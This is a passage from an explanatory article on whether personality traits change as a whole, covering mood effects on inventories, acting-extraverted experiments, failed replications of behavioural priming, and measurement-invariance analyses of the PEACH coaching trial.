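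Larger experiments at the University of British Columbia, reported in Hibbert's *The influence of mood on self-reported personality* (2018), found effects of both good and bad moods. In the first study, 185 students rated their personality in each mood. They described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic, when in the good mood. A second study, with 431 students, suggested that the good mood had raised extraversion and openness, while the bad mood had raised neuroticism. Hibbert calls the effect very small and doubts that it is a serious problem for personality inventories in ordinary research, where moods vary less than after a film chosen to upset people.

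Hibbert also examined the structure of the answers, meaning which items go together and how strongly each relates to its factor (its loading). This structure did not appear to change significantly between moods. That is reassuring for researchers who compare people with one another, but it doesn't show that mood shifted the items of a trait together. Suppose a bad mood adds 0.3 points to everyone's answer to "I often feel sad" and nothing to any other item. The average neuroticism score rises, but the correlations between items stay the same, because adding a constant to one item doesn't change who scores high or low on it. To test whether mood acts like a change in the latent trait, researchers have to compare how much each item rises with its loading.

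Mood may affect some self-ratings more than others. Querengässer and Schindler cite experiments by Sedikides (1995) in which mood affected people's ratings of behaviours they considered untypical of themselves. In Hibbert's data, highly desirable items may also have been more stable than others.

### A biased report or a measure of the present state

One interpretation of these results is that mood biases people's reports about an unchanged trait. Sad people remember sad events more easily, or treat their present feelings as evidence of how they usually feel, and so overestimate their neuroticism. Querengässer and Schindler prefer this interpretation. The other interpretation is that an inventory partly measures people's current state, whatever its instructions, and the higher score correctly reflects a change in that state.

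A single equation can represent both, with one term added to the latent-trait model:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + mood effect × current mood + error

Both interpretations allow the same mood effect, so we can't tell which is right from trait scores alone, but observing behaviour might help. If the inventory partly measures a neurotic state, the people whose scores rise most should also be the most irritable or easily worried during that hour. If sadness only distorts memory and judgement, their behaviour need not match their scores. Querengässer and Schindler recorded no behaviour, so their experiment can't test this.

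The rise in neuroticism after the sad film is too large to come from people accurately averaging over a month. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 480 waking hours in a month. Moving from one end of a seven-point scale to the other for one of those hours would change the month's average by about 0.01 points, but the neuroticism answers changed by about 0.3 points each.

If scores return to their earlier level once the mood has passed, the film did not change the trait. Half of Querengässer and Schindler's participants had the neutral session about a month after the emotional one, and the researchers found no sign that the order of the sessions mattered. The study therefore provides no evidence that the sad film had a lasting effect on scores, although the groups were small. Both interpretations predict that scores will return to their earlier level, so repeating the inventory can't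 show which is correct.

The experiments also give a rough estimate of how much mood might contribute to a coaching programme's results. If the sad film worsened mood by 1.59 standard deviations, the average for procedures that induce bad moods, then each standard deviation of mood changed neuroticism by about 0.2. Participants who felt half a standard deviation less sad on the day of the final questionnaire would score about 0.1 lower on neuroticism. That is too little to explain the change of about half a standard deviation in the PEACH smartphone trial, but more than the 0.07 by which self-improvement beat the waiting list in the study by Krämer and colleagues. The estimate assumes that relieving sadness has the opposite effect to inducing it.

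### Traits as distributions of states

The psychologist William Fleeson treats a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states, which makes the distinction between the two less sharp. For extraversion, researchers record how extraverted someone's behaviour is on many occasions in daily life. The average describes how extraverted the person generally is, and the spread describes how much their behaviour varies.

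Suppose a woman's extraverted behaviour averages 3 on a five-point scale and her brother's averages 4, each with a standard deviation of 1 from moment to moment. If their behaviour is roughly normally distributed and varies independently, she will be the more extraverted of the two at about a quarter of randomly chosen moments. She still often behaves like an extravert, even though she is less extraverted than her brother on average.

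A distribution of states summarises behaviour but cannot cause it. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) therefore adds an explanatory side, the social-cognitive mechanisms that produce those states. A woman may talk a lot at work because she wants to be promoted and at parties because she expects people to like her. If several such mechanisms produce extraverted states, an intervention could change one without changing the others.

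In this account, extraverted behaviour counts towards the distribution even when someone is only following instructions. But behaving one point more extravertedly than usual for a week raises the average for the year by only about 0.02 points, so the trait changes only if the new behaviour continues.

### Acting like an extravert for ten minutes or a week

Fleeson and his colleagues, including McNiel in 2006, instructed pairs of people to act extraverted or introverted during a ten-minute laboratory discussion. Margolis and Lyubomirsky (2020) summarise three such studies in *Experimental Manipulation of Extraverted and Introverted Behavior and Its Effects on Well-Being*. In all three, more extraverted behaviour increased positive feelings but did not affect negative ones, and introverts benefited as much as extraverts.

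Acting against one's disposition might still be tiring, so Zelenski, Santoro and Whelan (2012) gave people a Stroop test after a similar discussion. The test takes concentration because people typically have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Introverts who had acted extraverted did no worse on the test and felt no worse during the discussion. But ten minutes is not very long. Short, contrived conversations between strangers may also be a poor guide to everyday life, as researchers who later ran a week-long trial explain in The Conversation's *Happiness hinges on personality*.

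In that trial, reported in *Costs and benefits of acting extraverted* (Jacques-Hamilton, Sun and Smillie, 2019), researchers randomly assigned 147 people to act extraverted for a week or to follow a sham programme. A further control group of 76 people came from an earlier study and was not randomly assigned. Participants reported their feelings during the week and afterwards. On average, acting extraverted increased positive feelings and made people feel more authentic. The sham programme makes these effects harder to attribute to the researchers' attention or to having a task.

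Positive feelings rose less in the more introverted participants, who also had more negative feelings, were more tired and felt less authentic. Jarrett reports in *“Act more like an extravert” intervention has “wholly positive” benefits for many* that the researchers suggested a less intensive version, with more time to retreat and recover, might have fewer drawbacks.

Margolis and Lyubomirsky asked 131 American students to act extraverted for one week and introverted for another, in random order. They asked for "talkative, assertive, and spontaneous" behaviour in one week and "deliberate, quiet, and reserved" behaviour in the other. They avoided words like "outgoing" and "shy" because American students would see at once which was better. Before each week, they told students that research had shown the behaviour to be beneficial, so that expectations would be similar for both weeks. Students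 also listed five specific ways to carry out the instruction.

The table shows the estimated change during each week, in standard deviations of the scores at the start of the study.

| Measure | Extraverted week, first | Extraverted week, second | Introverted week, first | Introverted week, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.56 | −0.54 |
| Trait extraversion, Big Five inventory | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
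| Trait extraversion, second inventory | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Trait conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

The rise of 0.67 probably overstates the benefit of acting extraverted, because those students had just spent a week acting introverted, which had lowered their mood. Students who acted extraverted first, after behaving normally, gained 0.30, with an interval that just reaches zero. The evidence that acting introverted made students feel worse is stronger. Negative feelings fell during the first week in both groups, and Margolis and Lyubomirsky think this may be because of what they had told students about the benefits.

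In this study, introverts and extraverts did not differ clearly in how much they benefited. Margolis and Lyubomirsky mention several possible reasons for the conflict with the Australian trial, including different instructions, different comparison conditions and chance. They did not report on tiredness or authenticity, two of the three drawbacks that Jacques-Hamilton and colleagues found. Wilt, Sun and colleagues, who include members of the Australian team, suggest that extraverted behaviour may be a normal part of an introvert's life rather than a contradiction of it. Fleeson's distributions also give reason to expect this, but a week of acting as extraverted as possible could push people well beyond their normal range.

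### From acted behaviour to causes

Happy people may talk more because they are happy, so a correlation between sociable behaviour and good mood doesn't show which causes which. The acting experiments are better evidence because the researchers decided who would behave sociably. Something about extraverted behaviour therefore probably improves mood, at least for a while.

This is a problem for the simplest latent-trait model, in which cheerfulness and talkativeness go together only because extraversion causes both. If that were right, making people talk more without changing their extraversion should not affect their cheerfulness. Instead, they became more cheerful, as the network account of Cramer and colleagues predicts.

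An instruction to act extraverted can change how much people talk, whom they meet, how others respond and what they expect to feel. It might also induce a general extraverted state that produces both talk and cheerfulness, so extraversion could still be a common cause within a single afternoon, even if a lasting trait is not. An experiment that changed only how much people talked, with the topic, company and expectations held constant, would better test whether talking itself makes people cheerful.

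The small changes in trait scores are poor evidence that the trait itself changed. Students who switched to extraverted behaviour in the second week reported an increase of 1.53 standard deviations in that behaviour, while their trait extraversion score rose by about 0.1. Margolis and Lyubomirsky warn that students may have been recalling the past week instead of describing themselves in general, or answering in line with their instructions. Students who began with the extraverted week gained 0.12 on the Big Five inventory, then lost 0.14 in the introverted week. This reversal supports the warning, because a lasting change should have left some trace unless the week of acting introverted undid it.

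To find out whether the trait had changed, researchers would have to withdraw the instruction and see what people did next. Margolis and Lyubomirsky took their last measurement at the end of the second instructed week, before students had time to return to their own habits. Introverts in the Australian trial could behave like extraverts for a week, but it tired them and they felt less like themselves, which suggests that their disposition had not changed to match their behaviour. The students might likewise have returned to their habits once the instruction ended.

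## Priming: changing behaviour with unnoticed cues

People who read gloomy sentences or are told to be talkative know roughly what the experimenter wants, and may behave accordingly. Researchers hoped to avoid this problem with priming. In a typical experiment, participants come across words connected with a trait or a group of people during one task, then do something that seems unrelated while the experimenter measures their behaviour. Finally, the experimenter interviews them to check whether they noticed the connection. Participants who noticed nothing can hardly have changed their behaviour to please the experimenter.

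Few psychologists dispute the simplest kind of priming. People recognise the word "doctor" faster after seeing "nurse", presumably because thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve. The controversial claim is that a concept activated this way also changes what people do.

### Rude words and slow walking

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, built on William James's idea that thinking about an action makes a person more likely to do it. They suggested that people use closely linked mental representations to recognise rudeness in others and to be rude themselves, so words about rudeness should make people behave rudely without deciding to. Words about a group should affect behaviour less directly. For example, words about old people should activate the stereotype of old age, which includes slowness, and the idea of slowness should make people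 walk more slowly.

In their first experiment, 34 students took what they thought was a language test. Each of its 30 items gave five jumbled words, such as "they her bother see usually", from which students had to make a four-word sentence. Half the items contained a word about rudeness in one version of the test, a word about politeness in another, and a neutral word in a third. Afterwards each student went to find the experimenter, who was talking to an assistant and ignored the student for up to ten minutes.

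Students who had read rude words interrupted after 326 seconds on average, compared with 519 after neutral words and 558 after polite ones. However, 21 of the 34 never interrupted, so these averages depend heavily on the ten-minute limit. The three groups rated the experimenter as equally polite, which makes it less likely that the words had changed how students saw him.

For the better-known experiment, Bargh and colleagues wrote a version of the test with words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle". They left out references to slowness, though the list included "careful" and "cautious". As each student left, an assistant who seemed to be waiting for a professor used a hidden stopwatch to time the first 9.75 metres of the student's walk to the lift. Thirty students took part, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with 30 others.

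| | After words about old age | After neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| First group of 30 students | 8.28 seconds | 7.30 seconds |
| Second group of 30 students | 8.20 seconds | 7.23 seconds |

The differences are roughly 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations of the walking times, which is large for a five-minute word puzzle. By comparison, Querengässer and Schindler's sad film changed neuroticism scores by about a third of a standard deviation.

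None of the students said afterwards that they had noticed the theme or thought the words had affected them. Bargh and colleagues also questioned 19 other students in more detail straight after the word test. Only one saw a connection with old age, and that student couldn't say how it might affect behaviour. Words like "lonely" and "helpless" might have made people sad, so a further 33 students rated their mood after the test. Those who had read the words about old age were, if anything, in a slightly better mood.

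### Timing the walk with infrared sensors

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Behavioral Priming* that the experimenters' expectations had affected the results. An experimenter who knew which students had read the words about old age might talk and move more slowly with them, and the students might match that pace. An experimenter using a stopwatch can also press the button a little early or late.

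Bargh and colleagues say that the experimenter picked ready-packed tests at random, so Doyen and colleagues aren't quite right that the original paper reports no precautions to keep him from knowing who had read which words. But he went back into the room once the student had finished, and Doyen and colleagues found in their own study that a glance at the test was enough to identify the version.

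In their first experiment, 120 students in Brussels did a French version of the test. They took it out of an envelope themselves, and the four experimenters had never heard of the original study. Infrared sensors hidden in the corridor timed the students over the same 9.75 metres before and after the test. Those who had read words about old age took 6.27 seconds to walk back, and the others took 6.39. The published standard deviations give a rough 95% interval for the effect of the words, from 0.7 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower. This excludes the slowing of almost a second that Bargh and colleagues reported, but not a smaller slowing.

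In the second experiment, Doyen and colleagues manipulated what the experimenters expected. They recruited ten students as experimenters and spent an hour persuading five of them that the words would make people walk more slowly, and the other five that people would walk faster. The first person each experimenter tested was an actor who behaved as that experimenter had been told to expect. The researchers also made it obvious to the experimenters which of the 50 real participants had read the words about old age. They told the experimenters that the sensors were unreliable, so that the experimenters would time everyone with a stopwatch as well.

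| What experimenters expected after words about old age | Timed by | Words about old age | Neutral words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 | +0.43 |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 | +0.52 |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 | +0.06 |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 | −0.63 |

The sensors recorded participants walking more slowly after the words about old age, but only with experimenters who expected it (p = .014). With the other experimenters, the words made no detectable difference to walking speed, and the large difference on the stopwatch came from timing errors. In the original study, a separate assistant held the stopwatch and did not know which words a student had read, so such errors are a less likely explanation there.

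Doyen and colleagues conclude that the words have an effect only when the experimenter's expectations support it, but two other explanations fit the results equally well. One is that the words slow people down by a fixed amount, and the experimenter's expectation slows them down or speeds them up by another fixed amount. The sensor times would then imply that the words added about a quarter of a second and the expectation added or subtracted a little under a fifth of a second. The first experiment was too imprecise to rule out such a small effect of the words. The other explanation is that it may be easier to make people slow down than speed up, in which case the expectation could have produced the whole 0.43 seconds and the words none of it.

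With five experimenters in each group, chance differences between them also matter. Even participants who had read neutral words took half a second longer to walk when their experimenter expected slowness. Those experimenters may have acted more slowly with everyone, either because they were thinking about slowness or because they were naturally slower.

FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the 1996 study, by Doyen and colleagues and by Pashler and colleagues, and records both as failures. Hull and colleagues reported slower walking in 2002, mainly in people who think about themselves a lot. However, Doyen and colleagues note that an earlier successful replication also relied on imprecise timing.

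### Professors and football hooligans

Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that people who had imagined being a professor scored 13 percentage points higher on a trivia quiz than people who had imagined being a football hooligan. After other researchers failed to find the effect, Dijksterhuis helped design a replication across 40 laboratories in 19 countries, which O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues described in *Registered Replication Report* (2018).

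Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan, supposedly to produce material for a social psychology student. They then answered 30 general-knowledge questions, supposedly for a different student. A computer assigned the tasks at random and gave the instructions, so the experimenters didn't know who was writing about what. The main analysis covered 4,493 people from the 23 laboratories that had tested at least 25 men and 25 women in each group.

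The professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher (95% interval −0.71 to 1.00), or about one extra correct answer for every 24 people. Including all 40 laboratories changed the difference to −0.02 points. Before the large replication, Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had repeated the experiment and found an effect of 8 to 9 points, but only in men. In the large replication, the difference for men was 0.01 points.

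One later analysis gave a different result. When asked at the end, 63% of participants said there could be a link between the writing and the quiz. Among those who saw no possible link, the professor group scored 2.07 points higher (interval 0.57 to 3.57). This is what we'd expect if priming works only on people who don't suspect a link. The same kind of analysis across all 40 laboratories gave a smaller, uncertain effect.

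The subgroup result is weaker than it looks because, like the comparison of depressed patients matched on their improvement, it sorts people by something measured after the intervention. Participants were asked whether they saw a link after they had taken the quiz, so their answers may depend on which character they wrote about and how well they thought they had done. If the overall difference is near zero and people who saw no link show a gain of 2 points, those who saw one must show a loss of about 1 point. Suspicious participants may have resisted the prime, but sorting people this way can produce the same pattern even if the prime had no effect.

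The interviews give inconsistent results. In the first experiment by Doyen and colleagues, only four of the 60 students who had read words about old age mentioned the theme when asked. But when the students had to choose one of four pictures, they picked the old person more often than chance would predict. So people may notice a theme without being able or willing to describe it. A direct question can also suggest a link that people hadn't considered, which may be why so many people in the professor study said there could be one.

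### Why pooled estimates and replications disagree

Researchers who combine the published studies reach a much more favourable conclusion. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words connected with an action or a goal. *On Priming Action* (2016), a summary of this work, reports an average effect of d = 0.35, with larger effects for goals that people valued. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, included primes such as God and money, which don't name any behaviour. Their average over 862 effects was 0.37, and hardly changed when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

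Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked instead at 70 attempts to repeat a published experiment as closely as possible. The original experiments had an average effect of 0.72. The repetitions gave very different results depending on who ran them:

| Evidence | Number of results | Average effect d | Significant in the original direction |
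|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies, Weingarten and colleagues | 352 | 0.35 | |
| Pooled studies, Dai and colleagues | 862 | 0.37 | |
| Replications involving an original author | 18 | 0.40 | 12 |
| Replications by independent teams | 52 | 0.002 | 0 |

A pooled estimate of 0.37 could arise even if priming had no effect. The original experiments that Mac Giolla and colleagues examined had 63 participants on average. With two equal groups, a study of that size gives a significant result only if the observed difference is at least about 0.5 standard deviations. If the true effect is zero, about one study in 40 will reach that threshold in the predicted direction by chance, and those studies will show an average effect of about 0.6. If 60% of the results in a meta-analysis come from such studies, and the rest come from studies published regardless of their results, the average will be about 0.36.

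Filling a literature this way would take many unpublished failures, but fewer if researchers also try several outcomes or several ways of excluding participants and report the version that works. *Priming* (2026), a post on Replicability-Index, a website that audits psychological research, blames this combination of small studies, flexible analysis and selective publication. According to the site's *Priming MAY Work* (2026), priming studies have largely disappeared from social psychology journals, but the old ones can still be included in new meta-analyses.

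Dai and colleagues reply that they tested for such bias in several ways and that the effect survived. But every correction depends on assumptions about how the results were selected. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that nobody knows how common questionable practices were, so nobody knows how well the corrections work. The professor prime gives some reason to distrust them. In 2017, an analysis of 18 p-values from published studies of that effect concluded that they contained real evidence for it, but a year later O'Donnell and colleagues reported almost no effect.

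Defenders of priming also argue that its effects are delicate and depend on the setting, so a replication can fail for reasons nobody has identified. In *Understanding Prime-to-Behavior Effects*, Wheeler, DeMarree and Petty (2014) responded to the replication debate by setting out features that can affect whether the effects appear. But if the setting mattered this much, some of the independent teams should have found a favourable one by chance, and their results varied no more than chance would predict. Lack of skill is also an unlikely explanation, because more than 160 researchers took part. The original authors' 12 successes are harder to interpret, because only one was registered in advance, compared with 26 of the 58 unsuccessful replications.

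The replications and meta-analyses don't cover exactly the same experiments. Researchers may choose to repeat the most surprising findings, while the meta-analyses include more ordinary experiments, such as showing people words about achievement before a test. A reminder of a goal that someone already has may well affect their behaviour more than the word "bingo" affects their walking. Mac Giolla and colleagues argue that defenders of priming now need successful replications by independent teams, though they did not show that every such effect is zero. Replicability-Index's *Priming Automatic Behaviors* (2026) concludes more bluntly that the evidence does not support the claim that unnoticed words or images reliably change everyday behaviour.

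### A different selection of memories about oneself

If primes affect behaviour, they may do so by changing how people see themselves. Wheeler, DeMarree and Petty (2007) call this the active-self account in *Understanding the Role of the Self in Prime-to-Behavior Effects*. People can't think of everything they know about themselves at once, and the account holds that only the part in use, the active self-concept, guides what they do. A woman who remembers both lazy and industrious days may think mostly of the industrious ones after reading words about hard work, and then work harder. People might also mistake a primed idea for a fact about themselves, much as someone whose heart is pounding after exercise can mistake the feeling for anger.

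In the older theory, having a trait in mind is enough to produce the behaviour, but in the active-self account people must also connect the trait with themselves. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments by Dijksterhuis and others in which thinking about professors improved quiz scores but thinking about Einstein lowered them. People who had thought about Einstein also recognised words about stupidity faster when a word such as "me" came just before, presumably because they had compared themselves with him and felt stupid.

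The account has a clear consequence for trait questionnaires. People answer an inventory from whatever they currently have in mind about themselves, so words about sociability could raise someone's extraversion score for a few minutes without changing how sociable that person is. The change should also differ between people:

- Someone with plenty of sociable memories that don't usually come to mind should gain the most.
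- A strong extravert may not change, because she already thinks of herself as sociable.
- Someone with few sociable memories and many of staying at home may score lower, because the words bring the quiet evenings to mind.

Changes in opposite directions could cancel out, leaving the average score unchanged. This gives defenders of the account a possible answer to failed replications, since the 52 independent attempts mostly compared averages. They could test it by checking whether primed participants' scores are more spread out than unprimed participants' scores.

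DeMarree, Wheeler and Petty (2005), in *Priming a New Identity*, looked directly for changes in self-perception. They asked 111 American students, none of them African American, to write about a day in the life of either "Tyrone Walker" or "Erik Walker". They expected the name Tyrone to activate a stereotype of African Americans that includes aggression. The students then saw meaningless strings of letters for 17 milliseconds at a time, and after each one chose the word that best matched how they felt. Those who had written about Tyrone chose more aggressive words (p = .04). The effect appeared only in students who pay little attention to fitting in with others. DeMarree and colleagues had predicted this because such people rely more on their own feelings.

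The task may not have measured self-perception. If writing about Tyrone brought aggression to mind, aggressive words would be easier to pick out of a list whether or not the student felt aggressive, just as "doctor" is easier to recognise after "nurse". A second experiment, with 61 people, used the numbers 7 and 13 as primes and counted how often people chose words about luck. The predicted result was not significant with everyone included (p = .14), but became significant (p = .025) after the researchers removed one participant who had chosen luck words on 12 of 14 trials. Neither experiment used a personality inventory to measure the effect of the primes, so neither tests the prediction about trait questionnaires.

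### From a primed concept to a trait

In psychology, priming a trait means activating the concept of that trait. A student who has just read "intrude" and "obnoxious" has rudeness in mind but is no ruder by nature than before. The first experiment by Bargh and colleagues therefore shows at most a passing state, and it may not show even that, because one of the rude words was "interrupt", the behaviour they measured. The word could have made students more likely to interrupt without making them ruder in any other way.

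The explanation for the walking experiment has several more untested steps. The words are supposed to activate a stereotype, which activates the idea of slowness, which slows the walk. Bargh and colleagues measured how fast the students walked but not whether they had slowness in mind, and they measured mood only in other students. A list that includes "lonely", "forgetful" and "rigid" could also affect people in many other ways, so it is a fat-handed intervention, like a course of therapy.

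To show that a prime produces a trait-like state, researchers would need to measure the state separately and record several behaviours that the priming words don't mention. For instance, someone in a generally rude state should also be slower to hold a door or say thank you. Without these measurements, a reliable priming effect would show that a cue changes one behaviour, but not that it does so through anything resembling a trait.

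## Whether a trait changes as a whole or only in parts

Most priming experiments measured a single behaviour. A personality inventory records dozens of answers, so researchers who give one before and after a programme can check whether all the answers about a trait changed or only some. If the programme acted only through a latent trait, every answer should change in proportion to its loading on that trait.

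*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, by Tyler VanderWeele and Stijn Vansteelandt, proves that this rule applies to more than treatments. If any other variable is related to the answers only through the trait, its relation to each answer must also be proportional to that answer's loading. They applied this to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, using data on 12,135 people in an American health study. The scale's five items correlate much as they would if they all measured a single latent variable. An earlier analysis of the same study had found that more satisfied people were less likely to die over the next four years. For four of the items, people who scored higher had a 15% to 28% lower risk of death. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", their risk was only 2% lower.

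VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test rejected the hypothesis that one variable, life satisfaction, accounts for the link between answers to all five items and survival (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). So a set of items can look like one trait in a factor analysis and still fail this test. The failure doesn't show which model is right. There might be several latent variables, or one plus separate effects of some items.

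### The steps of a measurement invariance test

Psychologists who study trait change usually use a related method, measurement invariance testing. They fit the latent-trait model to answers from before and after a programme, adding one restriction at a time:

1. The same items belong to the trait on both occasions, but their loadings and intercepts may differ.
2. The loadings must stay the same. If the model now fits much worse, the items relate to the trait differently after the programme. For example, talking to strangers may be a poorer sign of extraversion once a coach has told everyone to do it.
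3. The intercepts must stay the same too. The average level of the trait may change, but this one change now has to account for the changes in all the answers.

Suppose three extraversion items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first, about parties, rises by 0.9 points, and the other two don't change. The model can still fit at the second step, because the party item may have a new intercept, but not at the third, where the intercepts must stay the same. If the trait rises by 0.6, the predicted changes are about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which is too little for parties and too much for the other two items. No other rise in the trait fits well either.

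If the intercept step fails, a change in the trait therefore cannot by itself explain how the answers changed, though people may still have changed a great deal. Estrada and colleagues (2015) found that people improved on several reasoning tests with practice, but a rise in general intelligence could not account for the pattern of gains.

### Which facets changed in the PEACH trial

In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (2022), Olaru and colleagues applied these steps to the PEACH smartphone trial, whose users had reported changing by about half a standard deviation on the trait they chose. They analysed the 552 people who answered the questionnaire at the end of the programme, and concentrated on the three most popular goals. 168 people wanted to be less neurotic, 140 more conscientious and 110 more extraverted. The inventory divides each trait into three facets,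 with four items per facet.

The table shows how much self-ratings had changed since the start, in standard deviations.

| Goal | Facet | End of programme | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More extraverted | Sociability | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Energy | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| | Assertiveness | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| More conscientious | Productiveness | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| | Organisation | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| | Responsibility | −0.09 | 0.19 |
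| Less neurotic | Anxiety | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| | Emotional volatility | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| | Depression | −0.22 | −0.36 |

The changes in energy, assertiveness and responsibility were not significant at either time. All the others were.

All three traits failed at the intercept step, neuroticism only narrowly. Olaru and colleagues judged this by the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, and counted a drop of more than 0.002 as a failure. In their simulations, this rule detected 73% of real violations and wrongly flagged 3% of cases that had no violation. The index fell by 0.018 for extraversion, 0.013 for conscientiousness and 0.003 for neuroticism. The loadings had passed the second step, so the facets still seemed to relate to their traits as before.

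Some facets did not change as a whole either. People in the neuroticism group became more optimistic after setbacks and more comfortable with themselves, which lowered their depression scores, but they did not report feeling sad or depressed any less. A reader who saw only the facet scores would conclude that they were less depressed. In the extraversion group, agreement with "Has an assertive personality" rose by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, while the other three assertiveness items stayed about the same.

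### An average that describes none of the facets

Among the three extraversion facets, sociability rose by 0.89, energy by 0.20 and assertiveness by 0.12. The average rise was 0.40, which is not close to the rise in any single facet.

If the facets have roughly equal loadings, a change in the latent trait should raise them all by about the same amount. Unequal loadings could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it, because sociability's loading would have to be 7.4 times assertiveness's. A standardised loading in this model is a correlation and can't exceed 1, so assertiveness's loading could be no higher than 0.14. Assertiveness would then share less than 2% of its variation with extraversion, too little for anyone to have chosen it as a facet.

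Chance is also a poor explanation for the difference between the rises in assertiveness and sociability. The published p-value implies a rough 95% interval for the rise in assertiveness with an upper limit of 0.30, about a third of the rise in sociability.

*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a similar problem with total cholesterol. HDL cholesterol protects against heart disease and LDL cholesterol raises the risk of it, so two people with the same total may face very different risks. A doctor who knew only that a drug raised the total couldn't tell whether patients were better or worse off. Likewise, a rise of 0.40 in extraversion that consists mostly of sociability may help someone make friends without helping them speak up in meetings.

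A total can still be a cause. Van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Composites Can Be Causal Too*, argue that a composite is causally relevant when its components affect the outcome through it. For instance, a lorry's total weight determines whether it can safely cross a bridge, whatever goods it carries. An extraversion score would be a cause in this sense if, say, the number of friends someone makes depended only on the total. The PEACH results don't test this, because they show what changed the facets but not what the facets affect.

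### What friends and relatives saw

Olaru and colleagues also collected ratings of 342 users from friends, relatives or partners, who filled in a shorter inventory. By three months after the programme, these informants rated people in the extraversion group 0.40 standard deviations higher on assertiveness, though those people's ratings of their own assertiveness had hardly changed. The informants reported no significant change in any other facet, including sociability.

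The evidence for this disagreement is thin. Informants rated nine facets at two times, which makes 18 comparisons, and about one in 20 will be significant by chance. The assertiveness result, with a p-value of .019, may well be due to chance. Only 54 people in the extraversion group had informant ratings at the follow-up.

Most informants also knew the person they rated very well, with an average closeness of 6.2 out of 7, so they may have been slow to change their view of the participant. Olaru and colleagues suggest choosing informants who see the relevant behaviour, such as colleagues for conscientiousness, and who haven't known the participant for long.

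### Groups that chose their own goals

PEACH users chose their own goals, so the groups differed before the programme began. Olaru and colleagues compared each group with everyone working on a different trait. At the start, the extraversion group was 0.77 standard deviations less extraverted than its comparison group. It was also younger, and most of its members were men and single.

Regression to the mean could explain some of the unevenness, because it is largest on the facets where people start lowest. The extraversion group started 1.11 standard deviations below its comparison group on sociability but only 0.40 below on assertiveness and energy. If scores three months apart correlate at 0.8, regression to the mean would raise sociability by about 0.22 standard deviations and the other two by about 0.08 each. That is only a small part of the difference in how much these facets changed.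 Regression to the mean explains even less for conscientiousness, where the group started about equally far behind on responsibility (1.14) and productiveness (1.23), but only productiveness rose.

Olaru and colleagues add that, in the trial's original analysis, people on the waiting list showed no change towards their goals, though this covered only four weeks.

The people working on other traits changed unevenly too. Seven of the nine facets failed the intercept step in the comparison groups. For example, feeling comfortable with oneself also improved in people who had not chosen to become less neurotic. So some of the changes probably came from something all the users did, such as thinking about themselves every day, rather than from tasks for a particular trait.

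### Explanations for the uneven changes

If extraversion is only a summary of separate habits, its facets need not rise together, so the PEACH results are unsurprising. But almost any pattern would fit the summary account, so these results support it only modestly. The network account is easier to disprove. If sociable habits encourage assertive ones, a large rise in sociability should gradually spread to other facets. Three months after the programme, assertiveness had risen only from 0.12 to 0.15 and energy had slipped from 0.20 to 0.17, so any such links are either weak or slow.

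The tasks may also have acted on sociability directly, since talking to a stranger every day gives more practice at being sociable than at being assertive. In another study that Olaru and colleagues cite, people who could choose only a few facets to change preferred sociability to assertiveness, productiveness to responsibility, and lower anxiety to lower volatility. PEACH users may have put their effort into the same facets. A common cause could still exist, and the programme could even have raised it a little. If all the facets load equally on it and the tasks had no direct effect on assertiveness or energy, the common cause contributed about 0.16 to each facet, the average rise in those two. That is less than a fifth of the rise in sociability.

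A third possibility is that people came to interpret the items differently. Someone who has spent three months thinking about her character may have a new idea of what "assertive" means. That would explain why she agrees more with the item that uses the word but not with the items that describe assertive behaviour. The invariance test can't distinguish this from a real change in one habit, because both alter an intercept. This explanation seems less likely for sociability, because users would have had to reinterpret several everyday statements in the same direction.

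Facets could also change at different speeds. Sociability might improve within weeks, and assertiveness only after a person has gained confidence in company. The follow-up gives little support to this, since the gap between productiveness and responsibility was 0.73 at the end of the programme and 0.74 three months later, and the gap between sociability and assertiveness grew from 0.77 to 0.85. Some facets may take years to catch up, but if so, the rise in sociability would not be evidence that extraversion as a whole had already changed.

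The main explanation is probably that the tasks had direct effects, which fits both what people practised and what people generally want to change. This does not settle whether extraversion is a common cause of its facets. To test the narrower claim that practice raises the whole trait, an experiment could randomly assign people to sociability tasks or assertiveness tasks. If the claim is right, each group should also improve on the facet it did not practise.

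### Uneven change with random assignment

Drug trials avoid the problem of self-chosen goals. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24 trials that randomly assigned depressed patients to an SSRI or a placebo. The data included 5,313 patients' scores after six weeks on the 17 symptoms of the Hamilton depression scale. Depression is not a personality trait, but the same reasoning applies. If the drug acts only on one underlying variable, it should have larger effects on the symptoms that load more strongly on that variable.

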